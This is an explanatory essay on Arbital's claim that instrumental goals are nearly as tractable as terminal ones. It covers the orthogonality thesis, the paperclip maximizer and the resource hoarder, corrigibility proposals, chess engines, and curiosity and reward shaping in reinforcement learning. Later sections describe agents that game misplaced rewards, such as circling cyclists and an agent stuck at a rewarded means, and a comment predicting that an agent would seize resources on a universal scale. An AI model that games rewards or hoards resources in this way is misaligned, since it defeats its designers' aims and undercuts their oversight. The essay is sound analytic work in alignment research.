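# Arbital's thesis that instrumental goals are almost as tractable as terminal ones

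## What the thesis says and which objection it answers

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* claims that an artificial agent that pursues something only as a step towards another goal can be almost as good at it as an agent that wants that thing for its own sake. It illustrates this by comparing two people who fetch milk from the refrigerator. The first wants to drink the milk, and has to open the door, find the carton and carry it to the table without dropping it. The second wants to fetch milk for its own sake, but has to do the same things and would hardly be much better at them.

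Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-time writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues for this thesis in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. "Tractable" here means achievable with a feasible amount of computation. The page, which he edited with others, was last updated on 27 November 2017. It first appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Most of that writing dates from about 2015 to 2017, and the discussion forum LessWrong later imported it, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The argument is informal, with no theorem or experiment. Yudkowsky describes what a competent planner has to do anyway and asks why instrumental goals would require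 much more computation.

### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and utility functions

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives the example of opening a car door in order to drive somewhere. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a person may enjoy chocolate regardless of what it leads to. The value of opening the car door depends on what comes later, so opening it is worth nothing if the engine doesn't work. Adding the's door's value to the value of the trip would therefore count the trip twice.

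A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. In Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent gives chocolate ice cream a score of 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected score of 0.5 × 8 = 4, a certain vanilla has 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate has 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the agent chooses the last of these. The scores only describe its preferences. Doubling them all would not change its choices, and the agent need not contain a table of scores for the description to fit. There is also no mathematical restriction on which outcomes score highly.

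Yudkowsky's argument compares two imaginary agents. The first is a paperclip maximizer. According to Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, its utility function, U0, is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. Paperclips stand in for any goal that humans would find worthless. The second agent is a resource hoarder, whose utility function, U1, counts the resources it has acquired and kept. U0 doesn't include matter or energy, but the paperclip maximizer still pursues them because it can't make many paperclips without them.

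### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

Both agents belong to a debate over whether intelligence constrains what an agent can want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known statement of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final (his word for terminal) goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent can pursue a silly aim. He allows for some exceptions, since a very dim system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

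Arbital's version has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a tractable goal, some agent in the space of possible designs pursues it. The strong form is that this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or specially complicated, and that its only difficulty is working out which actions lead to more paperclips. Some goals are hopeless by that standard. No one knows how to make a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero, and the number of apples on a table can't be both even and odd. The strong form implies that an agent with either goal would fail.

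In the main thought experiment for the strong form, aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield and search for high-yield plans without special difficulty. We also wouldn't forget to harvest food and eat it, since we would need to eat to keep making paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, and they would be no harder. So, the argument goes, such an agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be at making them for pay.

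The thesis could turn out to be false. For example, Arbital's orthogonality page considers the possibility that an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that the same defect would make it worse at planning. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to hold in practice, so he lets such difficulties count against it and refuses to exclude them by definition.

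### The selection objection

Yudkowsky states the selection objection without attributing it to anyone in particular. It holds that an agent with a terminal preference for acquiring resources will always be much better at acquiring them than an agent that seeks them only as a means to something else. If so, looking only at agents that are competent in the real world already filters out every agent that lacks the terminal preference. This objection doesn't depend on paperclips being pointless.

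The selection objection threatens the strong form of orthogonality, because it implies that an agent is at a heavy disadvantage if it has any terminal goal other than resources. The weak form would survive, since even a feeble paperclip maximizer, outclassed by every hoarder around it, would satisfy it. The disadvantage would apply to good goals as much as to worthless ones. An AI that terminally wanted people to flourish would also want steel and electricity only as means, so if selection removes the paperclip maximizer, it removes the benevolent AI too. Arbital uses orthogonality as a premise for two practical conclusions: that a nice AI is possible to build, and that a botched attempt won't turn nice by itself. The objection, if sound, would rule out the first.

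Both sides accept that a paperclip maximizer would seek resources. This follows from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will pursue many of the same means. In Bostrom's formulation, some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a rough test based on all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that can serve as computable, tractable utility functions. A class of policies, such as "acquire more resources", is convergent if it contains the best policy anyone could find for at least 90% of these programs. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and nobody can carry out the count, so judging whether a class qualifies relies on intuition. The claim allows exceptions. For example, an agent with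 a small, bounded task and a penalty for disturbing the world would gather only what the task needed.

The dispute is over whether an agent needs a separate desire for resources to seek them *well*. Arbital answers with a parody of the view that it does. In the parody, everyone on an airplane must enjoy buying tickets, because nobody boards without one, and no one could design an organism that ends up on an airplane without giving it a ticket-buying drive. People actually buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. In the same way, the policy that leads to the most paperclips may include a great deal of mining and building although U0 has no term for either. A separate term for resources could even lead to fewer paperclips, because the agent might keep steel that it should be bending into them. Arbital's convergence page applies this point directly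 to the selection objection, arguing that we can find powerful agents that survive without selecting ones that terminally value survival.

### The thesis stated exactly

The plane-ticket parody shows that an agent can do without the extra drive, but not how much worse off the agent is for lacking it. The selection objection is about that difference, and Yudkowsky's thesis answers it by holding that a resource hoarder should not be very much better at acquiring resources than a paperclip maximizer. Any competent agent already has to keep its small steps from spoiling its larger plans, and one more straightforward goal at the end of the chain should not usually add much computation or make the agent much worse at acquiring resources.

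Comparing the agents' final stockpiles or paperclip counts would not measure their ability. The hoarder would easily win on stockpiles, because the paperclip maximizer turns its stock into paperclips, and would just as easily lose on paperclips. The thesis also includes the words "straightforward", "usually" and "much", so it allows for a gap but claims that it is small.

In the comments under the orthogonality page, Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality holds if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically advanced. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He also thought 99% confidence in orthogonality was far too high, even if the standard were only 50%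 efficiency. Two people could therefore agree on how well a paperclip maximizer would perform and still disagree about whether "almost-equally" is good enough.

The alien case can't settle the matter, because its inference runs in the opposite direction. People who make paperclips as a means to wealth would be good at it, so an agent with paperclips as its *end* can be at least as good. The tractability argument starts with an agent that has resources as its end and concludes that an agent with resources as a *means* can be nearly as good. If we replace paperclips with resources in the alien case, we learn only that an agent that wants resources for themselves can be at least as good at getting them as one that wants them for some further reason. A defender of the selection objection can accept this and still say that the difference is enormous.

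The strong form of the thesis needs both inferences. If the alien case works, it shows that wanting paperclips for their own sake doesn't handicap an agent. But the people in that story work for money, which is itself a resource, and an objector could say that wanting resources made them so capable. The strong form therefore also requires showing that an agent loses little by not wanting steel and energy for their own sake. Otherwise, an agent that cares only about paperclips may fall well short of the people who made them for pay.

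### Science without a love of science

A parallel argument on Arbital's orthogonality page concerns knowledge. One might expect a paperclip maximizer to be a poor scientist. It has no curiosity, it wants only to peer at paperclips, and so it would never bother with electromagnetism and would fall behind more inquisitive agents. But whoever makes this prediction has noticed that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer can notice it too, and will then study electromagnetism. It needs to understand why some investigations produce useful knowledge, and it can do without any pleasure in investigating. (Humans do have curiosity as a separate drive, which matters for agents that learn by trial and error.)

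This reply relies on the concept of instrumental efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. An ordinary chess player should regard a modern chess program as efficient in this sense, so when the program makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. When the page was written, nobody knew of any agent that was instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity across the real world in general, and the clear examples came from very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe.

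For efficient agents, the science argument is close to true by definition. If you can see that a paperclip maximizer would do better by studying physics, and it doesn't study physics, then it isn't efficient. But the definition leaves open whether an efficient paperclip maximizer would need far more computation than an equally capable hoarder. A defender of the selection objection could accept everything said about electromagnetism and still argue that checking each experiment against its eventual yield in paperclips is prohibitively slow. The tractability thesis contradicts this claim, so the reply to the selection objection depends heavily on it.

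The orthogonality page has little else to rely on, because the Arbital copy has only a to-do note under the heading "Selection filters". The note is a reminder to separate naive failures to understand instrumental convergence from "more sophisticated concerns in multipolar scenarios", meaning worlds with many competing powers. The tractability page mainly addresses the naive version, while the later and stronger forms of the objection are about competition.

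### What the thesis does not claim

The tractability thesis defends orthogonality, the claim that for any tractable goal, the space of possible designs contains at least one highly capable agent with that goal. This claim does not cover how often such agents will arise. Bostrom makes the same reservation in a footnote, where he separates the logical possibility of a superintelligent agent with some chosen goal from the practical ease of giving it that goal. If a training method produced resource hoarders nine times in ten, that would be alarming, but it would not refute the thesis so long as the tenth agent was about as capable as the rest.

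The thesis also does not imply that every design can hold every goal. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to modify AIXI-tl to have a goal about how many diamonds exist in the outside world. To refute orthogonality, an objector would have to show that every other design shares this limitation.

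## How a planner serves one more goal at little extra cost

Yudkowsky breaks a paperclip maximizer's plan to mine other star systems into a chain of goals that get smaller further down. The top goal, U0, is the paperclip count. W1 is getting control of matter, W2 is exploring the universe to find matter, and W3 is building interstellar probes. Further down, W10 is collecting the materials for one probe in one place, and W20 is laying the next 20 sets of rails for a titanium cart. Near the bottom, W25 is moving the left controller upward.

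The resource hoarder's chain is nearly the same, since it also needs probes, rails and carts. But at the top it has only U1, "acquire and hoard resources", while the paperclip maximizer has both U0 and W1. Yudkowsky claims that tracking this one extra goal adds little to the thinking the paperclip maximizer must do at W10 or W25.

Yudkowsky gives each goal a single subgoal to keep the explanation simple, but a real plan would branch. A probe needs an engine, fuel and a guidance system, and there may be several ways to get each. Branching makes planning much harder, but it does so for both agents.

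### Conditional and unconditional subgoals

Every subgoal in the chain includes a condition. W1 is to control matter in a way that still lets the agent make paperclips from it. Without the condition, W1 becomes W1′, which is to control matter whether or not any of it can ever become a paperclip. The agent would achieve W1′ if it had steel and machines to bend it, but also if it had locked the steel in a vault that nobody could reopen.

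W1 is the part of W1′ where the prospects for paperclips are good (W1 ⊂ W1′). This means that E[U0|W1], the expected score on U0 given that the world is in a W1 state, is high. For example, suppose W1′ contains only the heap and the vault, both equally likely, and that the heap would yield a million paperclips and the vault none. If we ignore how long the paperclips last, E[U0|W1′] is 500,000. If W1 contains only the heap, E[U0|W1] is 1,000,000.

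Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains why an agent would have subgoals. An ideal decision-maker would score every action by its expected utility, as in the earlier ice cream example, using the probability of each outcome given that action. In the essay's example, penicillin raises a sister's chance of surviving pneumonia from 0.3 to 0.9, so giving it scores higher than withholding it. The calculation assigns no value to penicillin itself, because it goes directly from actions to outcomes.

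Subgoals become useful again when a plan has many steps, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and no agent can score them all. If some state B reliably leads to C, however B is reached, a planner can first look for a suitable B and then for a way to reach it. This saves a lot of computation, but it fails for any version of B that doesn't lead to C. For example, getting into your car is a good subgoal if you want to drive to the supermarket, but you wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in. That would achieve the unconditional subgoal of being in the car, but not the conditional subgoal of being in the car in a way that still lets you drive to the supermarket.

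Replacing U0 with U1 doesn't change the probabilities, which contain everything the agent knows about probes, rails and titanium. An agent that could score every action directly would therefore need to do almost no extra work to pursue paperclips. Real agents rely on subgoals, so they may have to do extra work to check that each subgoal still serves the goals above it.

### What every competent planner already checks

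The hoarder has to do such checks too. It would be bad at hoarding if it used the probe's titanium for rails, or if its launches destroyed the telescopes it uses to find matter. Yudkowsky argues that any feat of superintelligence requires many large and small strategies to work toward one future without interfering with each other. An agent that can't manage this can't build a factory, win a game of Go, or cross a room without tangling its limbs. W25 must therefore already fit with W2, W3 and the rest, and U0 adds one more condition to a long list. Most of the effort probably goes into working out how to build an interstellar probe at all.

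An agent could save effort by dropping the conditions on its subgoals, but then the subgoals would interfere with each other, as in a chess program where one part protects the queen no matter what.

A planner also doesn't have to go through the whole list at every step. Someone laying rails has to think about the ground and the next bend, but can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. Yudkowsky expects any efficient planning algorithm to use such independences. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, a related LessWrong post, gives the example of planning to decorate your apartment with paintings. You can leave open how to attach them to the wall, because you expect to solve that later without changing much else.

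Local planning is safe only if the agent's options have fairly limited effects. Yudkowsky's exception is a planner that searches so broadly that its options for laying rails include building an independent superintelligence that wants only to lay train tracks. That planner would need to check the distant consequences, but so would a hoarder with the same options, because the superintelligence would turn the hoard into rails.

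An agent that is efficient relative to humans should correct at least the divergences that humans can see. The gap between W1 and W1′ is one of these. People can see that unusable matter doesn't help make paperclips, and a human brain has trivial computing power by the standards of a superintelligence. Other side effects will be too subtle for any agent to foresee with the computing power it has.

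### The cost in numbers

The extra computation needed to serve a second goal depends on how often the planner makes far-sighted checks. As an invented example, suppose a project involves 10,000 choices, each of which takes 100 units of computation. Some choices also need a far-sighted check, which takes another 50 units per top-level goal. The hoarder checks only against U1, while the paperclip maximizer checks against both U0 and W1.

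| Choices that need a distant check | Hoarder's total | Paperclip maximizer's total | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,010,000 | 1,020,000 | about 1% |
| 10% | 1,050,000 | 1,100,000 | about 5% |
| One third | 1,166,667 | 1,333,333 | about 14% |
| All | 1,500,000 | 2,000,000 | about 33% |

At 2% the extra goal hardly matters, but if every choice needs checking, the paperclip maximizer spends a third more. Yudkowsky says that a supermajority of choices shouldn't require such checks, but he gives no measurement. A supermajority could mean only two thirds, in which case the paperclip maximizer would still spend 14% more in this example. That is hard to call "almost equal", so the thesis needs distant checks to be rare.

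The example probably overstates the paperclip maximizer's extra work, though, because it counts only checks against the top of the chain. Yudkowsky's point is that both agents also have to respect everything in between. Suppose each agent checks a W25 choice against every goal above it. The paperclip maximizer has 25 such goals (U0 and W1 to W24) and the hoarder has 24. Using the example's figures, the choice takes the paperclip maximizer 1,350 units and the hoarder 1,300, a difference of less than 4%. The paperclip maximizer's checks against U0 and W1 would also overlap. Most of the work in a distant check is presumably forecasting where an action leads, and the agent can read both the tonnes and the paperclips off the same forecast.

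On the other hand, a check against U0 could take more work than a check against U1. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay opposing the strong form of orthogonality, accepts that a paperclip maximizer can do science and hoard computing power without valuing either for its own sake. But "paperclip" is a human-scale concept. As the agent's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep translating between its newest description of matter and that concept. The essay argues that this translation is ongoing work, but doesn't estimate how much work it takes. The hoarder would also have to do some translating, because it needs to know what counts as "acquired" and "kept". For example, it would have to decide whether it still owns the matter in a probe that stopped responding a thousand years ago.

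### Competence and aim

Even if planning took both agents the same effort, they would make different choices. Suppose each can take one of two lots of matter. The first is 120 tonnes, of which only 50 can become paperclips, and the second is 100 tonnes, all of it usable. The hoarder takes the first and the paperclip maximizer takes the second.

The paperclip maximizer ends up with 100 tonnes instead of 120 because it chose according to W1, not because it planned badly. An observer who judges it by the weight of its stock is using W1′. The maximizer can tell which lot is larger, and it would take the 120-tonne lot if someone credibly promised it enough paperclips for every tonne it held.

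A planner will also stop gathering resources when gathering more no longer serves its goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person takes the car keys back out of their pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead. This doesn't mean the person is bad at driving to supermarkets. The paperclip maximizer is in a similar position once it has enough steel, because U0 counts the seconds that each paperclip lasts and steel in a warehouse adds nothing to the score. At some point it scores higher by bending the steel it has into paperclips than by sending out another probe.

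So a fair test would give both agents the same job, such as collecting the materials for one probe (W10), and compare how well they do it. If the agents chose to collect different amounts of matter, that could still affect which of them wins a conflict, but the difference would come from their goals.

### Five per cent and the choice of helpers

Yudkowsky also considers what would follow if serving the extra goal did take noticeably more resources. His example is an agent that wants to promote "fun-theoretic eudaimonia", roughly a future full of lives worth living. Such an agent might have to make sure that none of its computations are sentient. This concern could come up almost everywhere, so it is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. He supposes that the checks increase the computation required by 5%.

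Yudkowsky answers that a competent agent can simply accept the 5% loss. Delegating the work to more efficient helpers that just want resources wouldn't help, because they would keep what they gathered. Suppose a fixed computing budget can run either hoarding helpers that gather 105 tonnes or loyal helpers that gather 100. The agent gets nothing from the hoarders and 100 tonnes from the loyal helpers. The hoarders would be the better choice only if they handed over more than 95% of what they gathered, and they have no reason to do so unless something forces them. Yudkowsky concludes that no agent choosing so as to maximize expected U0 will build a helper that generally maximizes U1.

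This argument assumes the agent knows how to build a helper that shares its goal. Without that skill, it might build hoarders by accident, as human developers might. The argument also concerns what a paperclip maximizer would choose to build, so it doesn't settle what happens if the 5% loss matters in competition with rivals that don't incur it.

### Could an agent do without the top goal?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (LessWrong, January 2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the same built-in conditions but argue that instrumental goals are safer than terminal ones and that an AI might be built out of instrumental goals alone.

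"Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals" begins with someone whose only goal in the universe is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a subgoal, and now a melted oven or smashed eggs would be a problem, because the cake still needs both. Getting cocoa therefore comes with an unstated condition that the baker shouldn't ruin the other things the cake depends on. In Yudkowsky's notation, this is the difference between W and W′.

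The second case is a restaurant where a chef cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what future customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so the chef should put leftover eggs back where the others will look for them. Nearly every job in the kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money, so the chef will try to keep them available to everyone, whereas a chef who wanted only this cake might take them all.

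Wentworth and Lorell think that this resembles corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down and doesn't manipulate them. They admit that the chef is considerate only toward people who share the restaurant's goal, and might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. But if agents with very different goals need many of the same things, an agent that avoided interfering with those common needs would mostly stay out of everyone's way. So they suggest dropping the terminal goal. The idea is still a sketch, and one of the first tasks they list is to define exactly what an instrumental goal is, including all its implicit constraints.

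Max Harms, an alignment researcher who has tried to define corrigibility formally, replied in the comments. He agreed that an agent has good reason not to build limbs that work against it, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about helpers. But he pointed out that the chefs already work towards the same end, and that agents who know this about each other will want to coordinate anyway. He predicted that an agent with only the convergent subgoals would be fairly easy to build and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He saw no reason why it would respect agents with other terminal goals or let anyone else spend its money.

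The defence in the thread was that Harms was thinking about agents, while the proposal concerns goals and the constraints attached to them. If most terminal goals lead to roughly the same constraints, one can keep the constraints and ignore which goal they came from. The agent might still build many robots, but only in ways that left other plans intact. This argument depends on a convergence that nobody in the exchange demonstrated, and it doesn't specify whose plans count. In Yudkowsky's chain, the condition on W1 comes from U0 and protects the agent's ability to make paperclips, but it doesn't protect a neighbour who needs the same steel.

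Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raises another problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He groups the proposal with attempts to make AI safe by minimizing its impact on the world. He argues that a rule to minimize impact can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, because both change what people want, and even a plain fact can greatly change what they want.

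Wentworth and Lorell's hope would support the tractability thesis even if Harms is right about safety. If most top-level goals impose nearly the same constraints, the paperclip maximizer and the hoarder can use nearly the same routines for laying rails and building probes. After the defence, Harms described two ways to protect a top-level goal while working on a subgoal. An agent can check each action against the top-level goal, which takes a lot of computation when it pursues many subgoals at once. Or it can limit itself to local, reversible changes, which rarely do damage and so need far fewer checks.

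Another commenter under the post suggested a third way, for an AI that can't plan every motion of every robot jointly. The AI could run an internal market, with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, and base each local decision on those prices. Changing the goal from hoarding to making paperclips would change the prices, but the part of the agent that lays rails could go on working as before. According to a further comment, good plans match stable prices only under certain assumptions, including that one buyer's demand for a good doesn't depend on who else has it.

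## Evidence from chess programs, curiosity and learning agents

Yudkowsky's main example from real machines is chess. A programmer could build a chess program out of separate urges, such as protecting the queen and controlling the centre, that bid for each move. Yudkowsky points out that this has never been the most efficient way to play. The best programs look for the move that gives the highest chance of winning, given the moves likely to follow, so they protect the queen only when that helps them win.

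Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. A fairly strong amateur might beat the older engine and notice that it "likes to move its queen", meaning it moves the queen more often than winning requires. The same amateur couldn't find any such habit in the newer engine without a computer's help. The comparison is an illustration and cites no games.

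AlphaZero, introduced by DeepMind in 2017, gives firmer evidence because it was not programmed to value a queen. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs the expected result of the game and a probability for each possible next move. A search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue. The network starts with random settings and plays against itself, and training adjusts it to predict the moves played and the results of the games.

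McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They drew positions from 100,000 games and scored each position on many concepts. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks and pins. They then tried to predict each score from the activity in each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during a million training steps. They fitted each prediction formula on up to 100,000 positions and, for concepts with a continuous score, tested it on 30,000 others.

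Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal activity than from the raw board, so the network was computing something related to them. Early in training, its estimate of who would win depended mostly on material (which pieces each side has). King safety and mobility became important predictors only later. AlphaZero therefore seems to have learned to use the usual means of winning as evidence about the result, without a separate reward for any of them. But the method finds only correlations, so it can't prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

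Stockfish 8 is a harder case for Yudkowsky. It played far better than any human, and its formula gave separate scores to features such as material, mobility and king safety, which looks rather like a bundle of urges. But unlike separate urges, these scores fed into a single total, and the engine would sacrifice its queen if its search found a better total a few moves later. Still, a program that can't search to the end of the game needs some substitute for winning to judge the positions where its search stops. Stockfish's substitute became less crude when its developers added a neural network in 2020, and they removed the hand-written formula in 2023. The leading engines now combine search with learned evaluations.

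The history of chess programs supports Yudkowsky's claim that one goal works better than many unconditional urges, but it doesn't directly test his comparison between the paperclip maximizer and the hoarder. A direct test would require training one program to win and another to capture as much material as possible, then having both try to capture material and measuring how far the first fell behind.

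### Curiosity and the value of information

Exploration is a difficult case for an agent with only one goal, because nobody can predict what most discoveries will be good for. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there out of curiosity and finds treasure. It seems an agent without curiosity would have walked past.

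Their reply is much like Arbital's about electromagnetism. People already know that investigating odd things is sometimes useful, and an agent could learn this from past cases too. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. The agent would be estimating what is usually called the value of information.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has time to mine only one of two sites. The first will certainly yield enough metal for 100,000 paperclips. The second has a 20% chance of yielding enough for 400,000 and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected yield is 80,000 and the agent should mine the first. Suppose a survey would reveal what the second site contains. The agent would switch if the survey found metal and otherwise stay with the first site, so its expected yield would be 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 =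 160,000. That is 60,000 more than it would expect without the survey, so the agent should carry out the survey if doing so would reduce its output by less than 60,000 paperclips. If the second site could never yield more than 90,000, the survey would be worth nothing, because no finding would change the agent's choice.

A resource hoarder would do the same calculation, measured in tonnes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that enjoying surveys could even hinder it, just as becoming fond of pawns might hinder a chess player.

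The calculation can take a lot of computing, though. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It is the value of being in a situation with everything the agent has observed so far, minus the value of being there with only its initial beliefs. Finding an empty corner of a maze has positive value because it narrows the search. Watching random television channels has no value if the information can't lead to more reward.

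To explore perfectly by this standard, an agent has to plan through everything it might later learn. Common learning algorithms don't account for the value of information, and Lidayan and colleagues say this is why designers so often add bonuses for novelty or surprise. Such a bonus is a crude substitute for calculating that value, and it can go wrong. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may get stuck in front of a television.

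### Extra rewards for limited agents

So a drive to explore might help an agent that can't do the calculation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a designer should give a limited agent different goals from the designer's own. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3 × 3 grid, and the designer wanted it to eat as many as possible. One version of the bird got a reward only for eating. The other also got a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c was the number of steps since it had last taken that action in that situation. Repeating an action after two steps gave a bonus of 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9. They searched for the mixture of the two rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms.

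They varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, whatever its rewards. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always find a path to the worm, and the bonus didn't help. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

This is close to what the tractability thesis would predict, since the advantage of the extra reward disappeared once the bird could plan well enough. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for unlimited agents in general. But planning depth was only one of the limits they tested. In three further experiments the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked but had a poor picture of its surroundings:

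| Worms eaten per step | Random actions | Reward for worms only | Best mixture of rewards | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden until the bird reaches it | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room where two places look the same | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan that blows the bird away from the worm | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying actions the bird hadn't taken recently. The benchmark bird in this setting could also remember which places it had already checked. In the other two settings, the best rewards included a penalty for entering places that the bird's model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round. The benchmark in those settings was the best bird that avoided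 such places.

These results give some support to the selection objection. A designer who kept whichever bird ate the most worms would have kept one that also wanted something else. Any real agent, even a superintelligence, has limits. But the extra rewards made up for particular weaknesses, and a bird with a better memory or a better model would need them less. None of the experiments compared wanting worms as a means with wanting them for their own sake.

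### When a bonus changes the goal

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduces a kind of bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number representing how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it gets a bonus of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

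Suppose holding a key has a potential of 5 and not holding it has a potential of 0. If we ignore the discount, picking up the key adds 5 to the reward and dropping it subtracts 5, so the agent gains nothing by doing both repeatedly. With the discount, the bonuses over an endless run add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the bonus can't change which one is best.

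A flat bonus of 5 for every pickup has no matching penalty, so the agent can collect it forever. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting the ball, which can add up to more than the reward for scoring. In another example, a cyclist with a bonus for balancing may ride in circles and never reach the destination.

A potential-based bonus works more like advance knowledge than like a second goal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus leads to the same updates as starting the agent with better estimates of what its actions are worth. These estimates help the agent learn faster. According to the thesis, a competent agent would likewise value resources because it knows they help it reach its goal, not as a second goal.

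Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that such bonuses can change the best policy and describes several recent fixes. In one, Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed. They proved that if this potential is bounded and only increases, no learning algorithm can end up with behaviour that collects the bonus at the expense of the real reward. One-time bonuses for reaching a milestone are a simpler option. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), they avoid endless accumulation but can still change which path an agent prefers, while bonuses awarded at every step can give it a reason to prolong the task.

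Even a small misplaced reward can be disastrous when an agent maximizes its reward perfectly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the means has a reward of -1, and the end has a large reward but sends the agent back to the common state for a long wait. If the end's reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that keeps cycling through the states receives 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly sets the means' reward to 5, cycling yields about 1.03 per step in the faulty reward, while staying at the means yields 5. The agent therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is -1 per step, the worst possible outcome.

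Marklund and colleagues also show how such a mistake can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. People often choose something because of what it will lead to, but a common method of reward learning treats the choice as a sign that they like the thing itself.

The extra reward helped the bird because it planned badly. The agent in the three-state world fails because it pursues the wrong reward and plans well enough to get it. Results from weak learners therefore can't show that strong planners need extra drives, and a drive that helps a weak agent find food may hold back a stronger one.

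*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a case in which the best policy would solve the task, but agents usually failed to learn it. Agents in a small maze had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three "needs", for new views, picking things up and opening doors, and got a reward for reducing them. This reward could total at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs at once. Only 2 of 80 training runs solved the maze with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

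Yet on each of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more reward than an agent could get by giving up on the maze. In the settings with a reset action, the best routes Metoyer found used it once or twice and still reached the goal. A standard training method failed to find them. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the maze. These failures show how hard it can be to train a planner, but the tractability thesis is about how well a finished one can perform.

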